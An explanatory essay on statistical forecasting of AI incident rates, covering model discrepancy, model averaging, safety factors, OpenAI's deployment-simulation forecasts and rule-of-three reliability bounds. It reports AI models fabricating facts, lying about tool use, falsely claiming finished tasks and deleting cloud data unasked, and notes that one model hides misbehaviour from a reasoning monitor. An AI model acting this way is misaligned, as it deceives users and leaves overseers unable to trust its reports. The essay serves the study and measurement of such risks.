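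A second example in O'Hagan's lecture is closer to forecasting. An object in a hot liquid warms up, peaks at 12.2 degrees at time 2.2, and then cools as the liquid cools. An analyst who fits a slightly wrong formula to 91 observations, all taken before time 1, predicts a peak of 19.4 degrees at time 5. The standard deviation of the predicted peak temperature is only about 1.6 degrees. Someone who uses the early growth of a new type of misuse to forecast its peak could make the same mistake.

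Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a Gaussian process discrepancy to the straight line. The range for β became much wider and no longer narrowed around a wrong value, but it still did not include 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, within the range of the data, were accurate and improved with more observations. Predictions at an effort of 6 did not improve, because all the observations came from efforts below 4.

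They recovered the true β only after giving the discrepancy a realistic shape. They required it to be zero and flat at zero effort, and decreasing at two higher levels of effort. These constraints describe friction without specifying its strength. The same is true in *the ball-drop model*, a teaching example that estimates gravity from a falling ball. A standard discrepancy gives good predictions at times with data, but recovering gravity requires more prior information about the discrepancy.

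Even the right parameter does not guarantee a good forecast. With β = 0.65 and no discrepancy term, the straight line predicts 3.9 units of work at an effort of 6, while the real machine does 3.0. The wrong estimate of 0.565 gives a closer prediction, 3.4. An analyst who wants to extrapolate therefore also needs to know how the discrepancy behaves beyond the data.

### Why a learned discrepancy doesn't extrapolate

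A Gaussian process estimates the discrepancy from nearby observations. Far from the data, the estimate returns to the process's average, normally zero, which leaves the original model's forecast unchanged. The company could learn from its four quarters that the constant-rate model is 4 incidents too low at 4 million tasks. At 8 million, far beyond its data, the corrected forecast would drift back towards the constant-rate model's 24, which is 40 too low.

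A different statistical curve could continue the upward bend, but the choice of curve would then determine the forecast. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) splits the discrepancy into the error that remains at the true parameter values and the error from using wrong ones. This method accurately predicted how mirrors for chip-making machines respond to temperatures far above those in the data. But to make the parameters identifiable, the analyst must fix in advance the average of the remaining error over chosen parts of the range, at zero if nothing better is known. This default could mislead for the simple machine, because friction always reduces the work. Setting the average error to zero between efforts of 0 and 4 would give a β of about 0.57.

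Knowing how the incidents happen helps most. If the company learns from its reports that each incident involved two agents, it can replace total use in the model with the number of pairs of agents that work together. The forecast then depends on how use grows. A single fleet twice as large would have about four times as many pairs, and 64 incidents. If the growth came from a second customer with a separate fleet of the same size, there would be 16 + 16 = 32. The total number of tasks is 8 million in both cases, so any curve fitted to total use would give the same forecast for both.

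### Changes in a deployed AI system

Unlike the simple machine, whose friction is the same every day, a deployed AI system changes while the analyst is fitting a risk model to its records, often because its developer or users changed it on purpose.

The most obvious case is an update, after which the old incident rate describes software that few people still use. OpenAI's tests and an outside test gave conflicting results on whether harmful replies had become rarer with GPT-5, so a rate fitted to GPT-4o's records could have been too high or too low for GPT-5.

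A new tool or permission adds a kind of use that the record doesn't cover. If the assistant with 12 incidents in 40 million sessions gains the power to make payments, none of those sessions include payments, so the posterior for the incident rate in sessions with payments is the same as the prior the company chooses. The average cost of past incidents is also out of date, since a badly drafted email usually costs less than a payment to the wrong person.

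Safeguards affect both the amount of harm and the record of it. A trend fitted before the June 2023 ChatGPT update, for instance, did not account for the new barrier to jailbreak prompts. When a company replaces its monitor, the count of unsafe actions can also change because the count comes from the monitor. If the old monitor stopped 1,000 unsafe actions last year and the new one stops 700, either the agents have become safer or the new monitor misses more. The company can find out which by running both monitors on the same logs for a while.

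New users can raise the average incident rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose 35 million of the assistant's sessions came from experienced users, who had 7 incidents, and 5 million came from beginners, who had 5. The rates are 0.2 and 1.0 incidents per million sessions. If next year's 60 million sessions include 20 million from beginners, the company should expect 8 + 20 = 28 incidents, not the 18 it would predict from the overall rate. Using separate rates for the two groups corrects this error, provided the company knows which users are beginners.

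People who misuse a system also respond to how widely it is used. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker who gains more from a larger fleet but pays the same to develop the attack. If the attack costs $1 million and earns $2 per agent, it loses money against 400,000 agents and makes money against 600,000. So the incident rate could stay close to zero for years and then jump without any change in the software. In their analysis of an arms race, defenders must also keep improving detection to match the attackers' growing abilities. Unless the company keeps investing in detection, a detection rate measured once will tend to overstate later detection.

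Finally, people may act on the forecast. If the company foresees 64 incidents and splits its fleet into two separate halves, it should then expect 32. The original forecast will look twice as high as it should have been, even though it was right about what would have happened without the split. Similarly, a reassuring forecast can look too low if it leads the company to remove a safeguard. Forecasters can reduce this confusion by stating in advance which safeguards and permissions they assume and by giving a second forecast for the planned response. Even so, nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had acted differently.

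### What experts see as missing

Jackson and colleagues summarise a workshop where 22 experts discussed many of these problems. They describe most AI risk models as snapshots that show one likely path of attack against a fixed defence. But an attack may last weeks, and both sides keep changing tactics during that time. Modellers could add these reactions to the risk model, but each needs new parameters, which adds uncertainty. The alternative is to keep the models simple and replace them often, though participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

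The group wanted modellers to revise their estimates when new evidence appeared, as well as on a schedule. Such evidence could be a much more capable model, a new type of attack or a failed assumption. To make this possible, modellers would keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each. This seems worth doing even for a small company. The company in the example could usefully list "The agents do not share files", because someone could notice when it stopped being true.

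Jackson and colleagues also find that AI risk models mostly lack retrospective validation, such as backtests. Flood models can be checked against flood records, but the catastrophes that concern the workshop have not occurred, and there are few records of near misses. For cyberattacks, sources disagree about the damage, so even a past event may not give a clear figure to test against. This problem applies less to everyday failures. A company with a dozen incidents a year can and should compare its forecasts with the outcomes.

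Where outcomes are missing, the participants suggested checking parts of a model. Some developers already run trials in which beginners try to complete a hacking task with an AI's help, and modellers could use the results to test the corresponding step in a risk model. They can also vary each parameter to see how much the final estimate changes. This shows which parameters deserve more research, but it can't reveal a cause that the model leaves out. The constant-rate model has no parameter for pairs of agents, so varying its parameters would not show that pairs matter.

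Estimating what would happen without AI is also becoming harder. As criminals use AI for more of their ordinary work, fewer attacks made without it remain to serve as a baseline. A model that adds the effect of AI to a baseline from older attacks depends on figures that nobody can update by observation. Jackson and colleagues suggest that direct experiments may eventually be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

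### Keeping several models

The workshop's main answer to uncertainty about a model's form was to keep several models. Different decisions may need different models anyway, since a model that shows whether a system has crossed a risk threshold may be poor at comparing safeguards. Jackson and colleagues argue that analysts can be more confident when models with different assumptions agree. Disagreement between the models shows which assumptions matter.

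Bayesian model averaging combines the forecasts by giving each model a weight:

weight of a model ∝ prior probability × probability of the records under the model

The company's four quarters of data are about 6.6 times as probable under the pairwise model as under the constant-rate model. With equal prior probabilities, the pairwise model gets 87% of the weight, and the weighted average of the two models' forecasts for 8 million tasks is 59 incidents, close to the true 64.

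But someone first has to think of the pairwise model. If the company instead compares the constant rate with a model in which incidents don't depend on use at all, the constant rate gets 99.9% of the weight. The forecast is back to 24 and looks well supported. Model averaging only compares the models on the list with each other. If all of them are wrong, more records will usually shift almost all the weight to the one that fits the past best. Including the pairwise model with a prior probability of 1% wouldn't help much. It would end up with 6% of the weight, and the average forecast would be 26 or 27.

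Jackson and colleagues cite weather forecasting, where averaging models produces calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection does. Forecasters can check their models against new observations every day, but AI risk modellers can't do this for catastrophes. Risk models may also agree because they use the same experts or benchmark, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

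The workshop report suggests that models could agree on which safeguard works best even if they disagree about the amount of harm. This can fail when the models disagree about the cause. Suppose the company can either make every agent 30% less likely to cause an incident or split the fleet into two separate halves. These are the forecasts for 8 million tasks:

| | Constant-rate model | Pairwise model |
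|---|---|---|
| No change | 24 | 64 |
| Agents 30% safer | 17 | 45 |
| Fleet split in two | 24 | 32 |

Splitting the fleet is the better choice under the pairwise model, but the constant-rate model predicts no benefit from it. If the company used the constant-rate model, it would underestimate the harm and choose the wrong safeguard.

### Recent data, alarms and safety factors

Giving old records less weight helps when a rate drifts slowly, but it helps less when growing use takes the system into a range nobody has observed. If the company gives each quarter's records half the weight of the next quarter's, the estimated rate rises from 3 to 3.5 per million and the forecast rises to 28. Using only the latest quarter raises the forecast to 32, which is still half the true number, and leaves just 16 incidents to estimate from.

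Change detection is used to find when a rate shifts. Suppose an update doubles the rate for the assistant with about one incident a month. The company might raise an alarm if it records at least seven incidents in three months. With no change in the rate, there would be about a 3% chance of a false alarm in any three-month period. After a doubling, the alarm would have only a 39% chance of going off in the first three months. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but also cause more false alarms.

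Companies often know the date of a change, so they don't need an algorithm to find it. When Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, anyone forecasting California's collisions could have removed its fleet from the model the same week. After an update, the company can estimate a new rate from the release date onward, using the old rate as a prior with reduced weight. Alarms are better suited to changes that nobody announces, such as a new method of misuse, though they can't forecast those changes.

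A safety factor allows for unknown errors by multiplying the estimated rate, for instance by two. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. For a rate that comes only from simulations, some allowance of this kind makes sense, because the simulation will have left things out. Choosing its size is harder. In the pairwise example, the ratio of true to forecast incidents is

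use² / (3 × use) = use / 3

with use in millions of tasks. At 8 million tasks the company would need a factor of about 2.7, and at 16 million about 5.3. A fixed factor of two would be too small for either, although it would have been more than enough for every quarter in the record.

Past forecast errors are a better basis for choosing a safety factor than a round number, but only for similar forecasts. The AI Incident Database's recorded totals for 2022 to 2025 were 5% to 24% above the hackathon team's central forecasts, so multiplying those forecasts by 1.25 would have covered all four years. But the forecasts looked only about a year ahead, so we can't use their errors to work out what factor would be enough for 2030. A safety factor also has a drawback, since an insurer that doubles every rate will lose its safer customers to competitors.

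### Scenarios that can be tested early

The company can show its uncertainty about the model's form by forecasting incidents under several scenarios. For 8 million tasks, it could forecast 24 incidents if they grow in proportion to use, 32 if two separate fleets share the work, and 64 if all the agents work together. These forecasts are more useful than a single forecast of 40 because each comes with a cause that someone can investigate. But 64 isn't an upper limit, since a fault that spreads beyond pairs of agents could cause far more incidents.

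Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored, but the company can test them early by increasing use in stages. At 5 million tasks in a quarter, the constant-rate model predicts 15 incidents and the pairwise model predicts 25. If 25 occur, the records from all five quarters are about 37 times as probable under the pairwise model as under the constant-rate model, up from 6.6 times after the first four quarters. The company would then have strong evidence against the constant rate before it reached 8 million tasks.

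Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing of this kind for groups of agents, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the exposure to possible harm. Whatever might cause the incidents has to vary from one stage to the next. If the company goes from 4 to 5 million tasks by adding small, separate fleets, it will learn little about one large fleet with the same total use.

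## Can usage logs predict how often a new model will misbehave?

Increasing use in stages reveals a system's faults only after people have started to use it. OpenAI has tried to estimate a new model's rate of misbehaviour before release, by running the model on conversations that people had with its predecessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe this method, deployment simulation, and compare its forecasts with what the models did after release. It has five steps:

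1. Draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of tracked categories.
4. Grade every reply for each category, and freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade a sample of the model's real replies in the same way, and compare the rates.

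The grader is another language model with fixed instructions, and it labels only the last reply in each conversation. The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The data were about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 with four releases in the GPT-5 series: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, which left three releases to forecast, or 60 pairs of a category and a release. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

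The sample leaves out much of what people do with these models. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. An insurer of AI agents would therefore learn little from these rates about its own customers.

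### What the forecast is a forecast of

The simulation predicts how often a grader will object to a reply, which is only one factor in a risk model:

expected harms = replies × misbehaviour rate × probability that a misbehaving reply causes harm

The last factor, how much harm each instance causes, must come from elsewhere, and it differs greatly between categories. In "calculator hacking", for example, the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as if it had searched for something. This will rarely hurt anyone, whereas unsafe advice to a suicidal user can be fatal.

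Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it hides the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all misbehaving replies, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate. As with unreported incidents, someone would have to check a sample by other means to find the true rate. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, though Williams and colleagues accept that the graders may be imperfect.

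### Comparison with OpenAI's older tests

OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across the 60 pairs.

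That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, and common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with about 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

Predicting whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's older method, which tests each model on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The older tests cover nine of the 20 categories, so there are 27 changes to compare over the three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories,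 the simulation was correct for 84% of the changes that large.

Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism. No model had produced an unsafe reply to the tests' extremism prompts, so the tests predicted no change each time. These misses count the same weakness of a fixed set of prompts three times. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of the remaining 10 changes and the older tests on 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older tests 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

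The 92% also covers only cases selected by how much the real rate changed, which a developer can't know before a release. The developer knows only what the simulation predicts. The simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the same 27 cases. The rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12, and by at least that factor in 7. A large predicted change is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't reliably show how large the real change will be.

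The older tests are a particularly bad guide to how much a model has improved. In these tests, the share of self-harm prompts that produced an unsafe reply fell by about three quarters from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from 5.1% to 1.3%. In real traffic, the rate of unsafe self-harm replies fell by only a third, from 5.6 to 3.7 per 100,000, and this fall could be due to chance. This is further reason to doubt the size of the improvement that Mengesha and colleagues estimated from such tests.

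### Comparison with assuming no change

A developer can also forecast without any simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. On the score that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance, the simulation did not beat this assumption. Suppose a forecast gives a misbehaviour rate *p*, and the grader then flags *K* of *N* real replies. The score is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

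The analysts scored each forecast by its average logarithmic score over the replies, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. For GPT-5.4, they then averaged the difference between the two forecasts' scores across the 20 categories. The simulation scored better in 11 of them but slightly worse on average.

If the two forecasts were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. To test the average difference against this assumption, a program reversed the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual average did (p = 0.66), so this is no evidence that the simulation is better.

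The score gives more weight to common misbehaviour. Being wrong by a factor of two costs about 100 times as much at a rate of 300 per 100,000 as at a rate of 3. Three categories therefore decided most of the result: fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. The table shows them with three others, in replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
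|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation scored best on lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the forecast was only 4% too low. But it lost about as much on fabricated facts, whose rate had hardly changed, and more on calculator hacking. Its scores in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out.

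Williams and colleagues say that in practice they care more about the factor by which a forecast is wrong, regardless of how common the misbehaviour is. The simulation had no clear advantage on this measure, since the median factor across the 20 categories was about 1.5 for both it and the no-change forecast. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly because the simulation makes errors even when nothing has changed. The no-change forecast can't warn of a change, so a developer may still want the simulation, but should expect false alarms.

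### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later found two mistakes and corrected them. These are the p-values at each stage, where a low value favours the simulation:

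| Forecasts | Against no change | Against the older tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team hadn't seen the outcomes when it made the April forecasts, so it could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not convincingly beat either alternative. OpenAI's announcement describes the forecasts simply as pre-registered.

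The corrections also show how much one wrong number can change the result of such a test. Someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. That number alone accounts for the rise from 0.20 to 0.66.

The second mistake had weakened the forecasts from the older tests. The team corrected it after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation that the simulation is better.

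The older tests were also a fairly weak baseline for this comparison. They measure the share of difficult prompts that a model fails, so the team had to convert this share into a rate for ordinary traffic. For each category, they fitted a two-parameter line to only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent crime, and the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

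### Changed traffic or an unfaithful simulation

This kind of forecast can be wrong for two reasons. People may use the new model differently from the old one, so the sampled conversations are out of date. Or the model may behave differently in the simulation than in the real product, for example because a tool doesn't work the same way.

After release, the developer can separate the two by running another simulation of the new model, this time on conversations from its own users. The traffic is then correct, so any remaining gap must come from the simulated environment, apart from chance. Written as ratios:

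forecast / real rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / real rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed traffic, and the second measures the effect of an environment that doesn't accurately reproduce deployment. These effects can cancel. If out-of-date conversations double the forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right, but the developer should not expect the errors to cancel next time.

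For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. The worst was for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but the behaviour became three times as common as under GPT-5.2. A developer who trusted the forecast might have stopped working on the problem. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error came from generating the simulated replies with different software from the real product, a difference they say they have since fixed.

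The calculated worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfectly faithful simulation. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, whereas they can't know in advance how users will change. Still, 2.5-fold is a large error here, since only six of the 20 categories changed by more than that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimate also comes from a single release that did not greatly change what the model could do. Even a perfect simulation would not help predict misbehavior involving a new capability, such as making payments, that the old conversations don't cover.

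The study replaces only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model's answer or what would happen next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Traffic also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that, in the typical category, the weekly misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product, such as new standing instructions to the model. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to cover many kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

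### Coding agents

The environment is much harder to reproduce for an agent that edits files and sends network requests. One task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and each can change what the next one returns. The developer can't let the unreleased model act on live systems either, because it might cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent.

OpenAI therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees, it gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, and a database of past tool calls with their results. The simulator also had read-only access to network services.

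Another model tested the simulation's realism by comparing each simulated result with the real one and guessing which was real. It picked the simulated result 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing at random. A poor judge would also be right about half the time, so this result depends on how good the judge is. Better evidence comes from simulating GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic, where the simulated misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones.

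### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can run the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The misbehavior rates in these replies differed from the real rates in ChatGPT by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent OpenAI data. The WildChat simulations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

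An outsider would also have to grade replies without seeing the model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Removing the reasoning raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but not to price insurance. GPT-5.1 did show calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations were with models that predated the behaviour.

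The errors were much larger for six categories related to tools and longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample contains few of the situations in which agents fail.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply showed any misaligned behaviour. For 11 of the models, they compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and found the two almost identical. This suggests that the ranking is not specific to WildChat. However, the comparison did not use the other companies' real traffic, so it does not show how accurate the rates are. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

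### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. To forecast how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave, OpenAI had it reply to recent GPT-5.4 conversations. This forecast has never been fairly tested, because the simulation later changed so much that the real GPT-5.5 rates were no longer comparable with the forecast ones (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, July 2026). A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old software and graders and running them again after release.

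For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared two simulations on the same GPT-5.5 conversations, one with the new model and one with GPT-5.5. An error in the simulated environment cancels out of this comparison if it affects both models equally. The simulations predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and false claims to have finished a task would fall by about 30%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for the number of categories, so with 20 categories, about two would pass this test even if nothing had changed.

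OpenAI's later simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic was more faithful than the original study's worst cases. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

The closest thing to a test against real outcomes comes from coding by OpenAI's own staff. A simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that it found increases of "similar magnitude" when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This gives the method some support, but the card gives no figures for the comparison. Some of the simulated tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's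 traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) forecasts a change in the other direction. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious actions by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. Because there were so few flags, the reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, allowing only for chance. The smaller GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags against 66 in 50,319 tasks, a reduction of 36%, with a range from about 6% to 57%. The card's sections on safety and alignment contain no new forecast for ChatGPT and no information on how the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol turned out.

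The flags for GPT-6 Astra also depend on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports in the same card that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could come from worse detection. For worse detection to explain the whole fall, the monitor would have to catch serious actions by GPT-6 Astra less than half as often as those by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could check this by planting the same serious actions in records of both models' work.

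## What can the records say about accidents that have not happened yet?

OpenAI could compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor because both models took dozens of serious actions in simulation. But many of the accidents that worry insurers and regulators most have never happened. A record with no accidents still limits how high the accident rate can be, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

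### The rule of three

Suppose each of *n* sessions has the same probability *p* of a certain accident, independently of the others. The probability of getting through all of them without one is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because log(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. After a million sessions without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 3 per million.

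A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a roughly 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of appearing in a sample of 1 million. If the developer sees no failures and releases the system, a billion conversations will produce about 100 of them. The developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure, and a grader that never misses one, to show by testing alone that the rate is below one in 10 million. In their simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misalignment at about 0.003% of traffic, the bound that 100,000 conversations without a failure would give. They leave rarer failures to stress tests.

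### Deaths per mile

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, applied this rule to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

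Waymo's driverless cars have covered 271.3 million miles, which is close to that distance, and were involved in at least two fatal crashes in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit him. Neither Waymo seems to have caused its crash, but the human figure includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include both crashes.

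With *k* fatal crashes, the upper bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer would have a 5% chance:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

If there were only two deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate is about twice the human rate, so the record can't show that its cars are less deadly than human drivers. It doesn't suggest that they are more deadly either, since human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. The comparison is rough because the human figure includes rural roads and motorways. Waymo's much lower rate of injury crashes makes fewer deaths likely, provided its cars avoid fatal crashes about as well as other injury crashes.

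Like Waymo's injury rates, this calculation pools every software release. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. If the latest release had driven 10 million miles without a death, that record would show only that its rate is below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier releases are still some evidence if the update changed little, but a repair can introduce a new fault. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can raise the failure rate.

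*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a way to use miles driven under old conditions as evidence about new ones when an assessor has good reason to think the new conditions are no more dangerous. Its example is a car that stays in the same city as the seasons change from autumn and winter to spring and summer. For a software update, the assessor would need a reason based on something other than the old miles, such as the results of running both versions through the same simulated traffic.

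### What running without failure can't show

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems with far stricter targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical equipment in airliners. This target isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it could still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They describe the failure rate with a gamma prior, like the one the company used for its incident rate. If the prior has shape *a* and rate *b*, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

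((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will last another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require first watching it run for a billion hours, or 114,000 years for a single copy. A stronger prior shortens the wait, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, where the target is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the observer has to believe in that median almost from the start.

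Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could fill the gap and found that it helped only a little. If a development method has succeeded in all ten previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion should still give the next one a 1/12 chance of failing. Finding and repairing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one control system, almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

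A popular chatbot might have a billion conversations in a day, so it gains experience far faster than an airliner. But those conversations are with the public, so the developer would learn the failure rate by letting the failures happen. The developer could simulate the conversations instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible. The result depends on whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that judges the outcomes is right. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they had set a numerical limit for all systems, since what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence.

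### Starting from the worst prior

When the prior matters this much, an assessor shouldn't have to invent a complete one. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few or no failures, details of the prior that the assessor never meant to assert can decide the conclusion. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial prior belief. Of all the priors consistent with that belief, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

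Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is at most 0.109 per 100 million miles, a tenth of the human figure, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1.09. For a record without deaths, the worst prior has only two possible rates. It gives 90% to a rate of 0.109, the highest that the belief allows. The other 10% goes to a rate just above 1.09, because a car that only just misses the requirement is the unsafe car most likely to get through the test. After *E* hundred million miles without a death, the confidence is

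0.9 × e^(−0.109E) / (0.9 × e^(−0.109E) + 0.1 × e^(−1.09E))

This reaches 95% confidence after 76 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who started out 80% sure would need 159 million miles, and one who started out 50% sure would need 300 million, slightly more than under the rule of three. The method shows how much of the final confidence the assessor already had before the test, but it doesn't overcome the limit that Littlewood and Strigini described. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also covers records that contain some failures, which is more realistic for AI.

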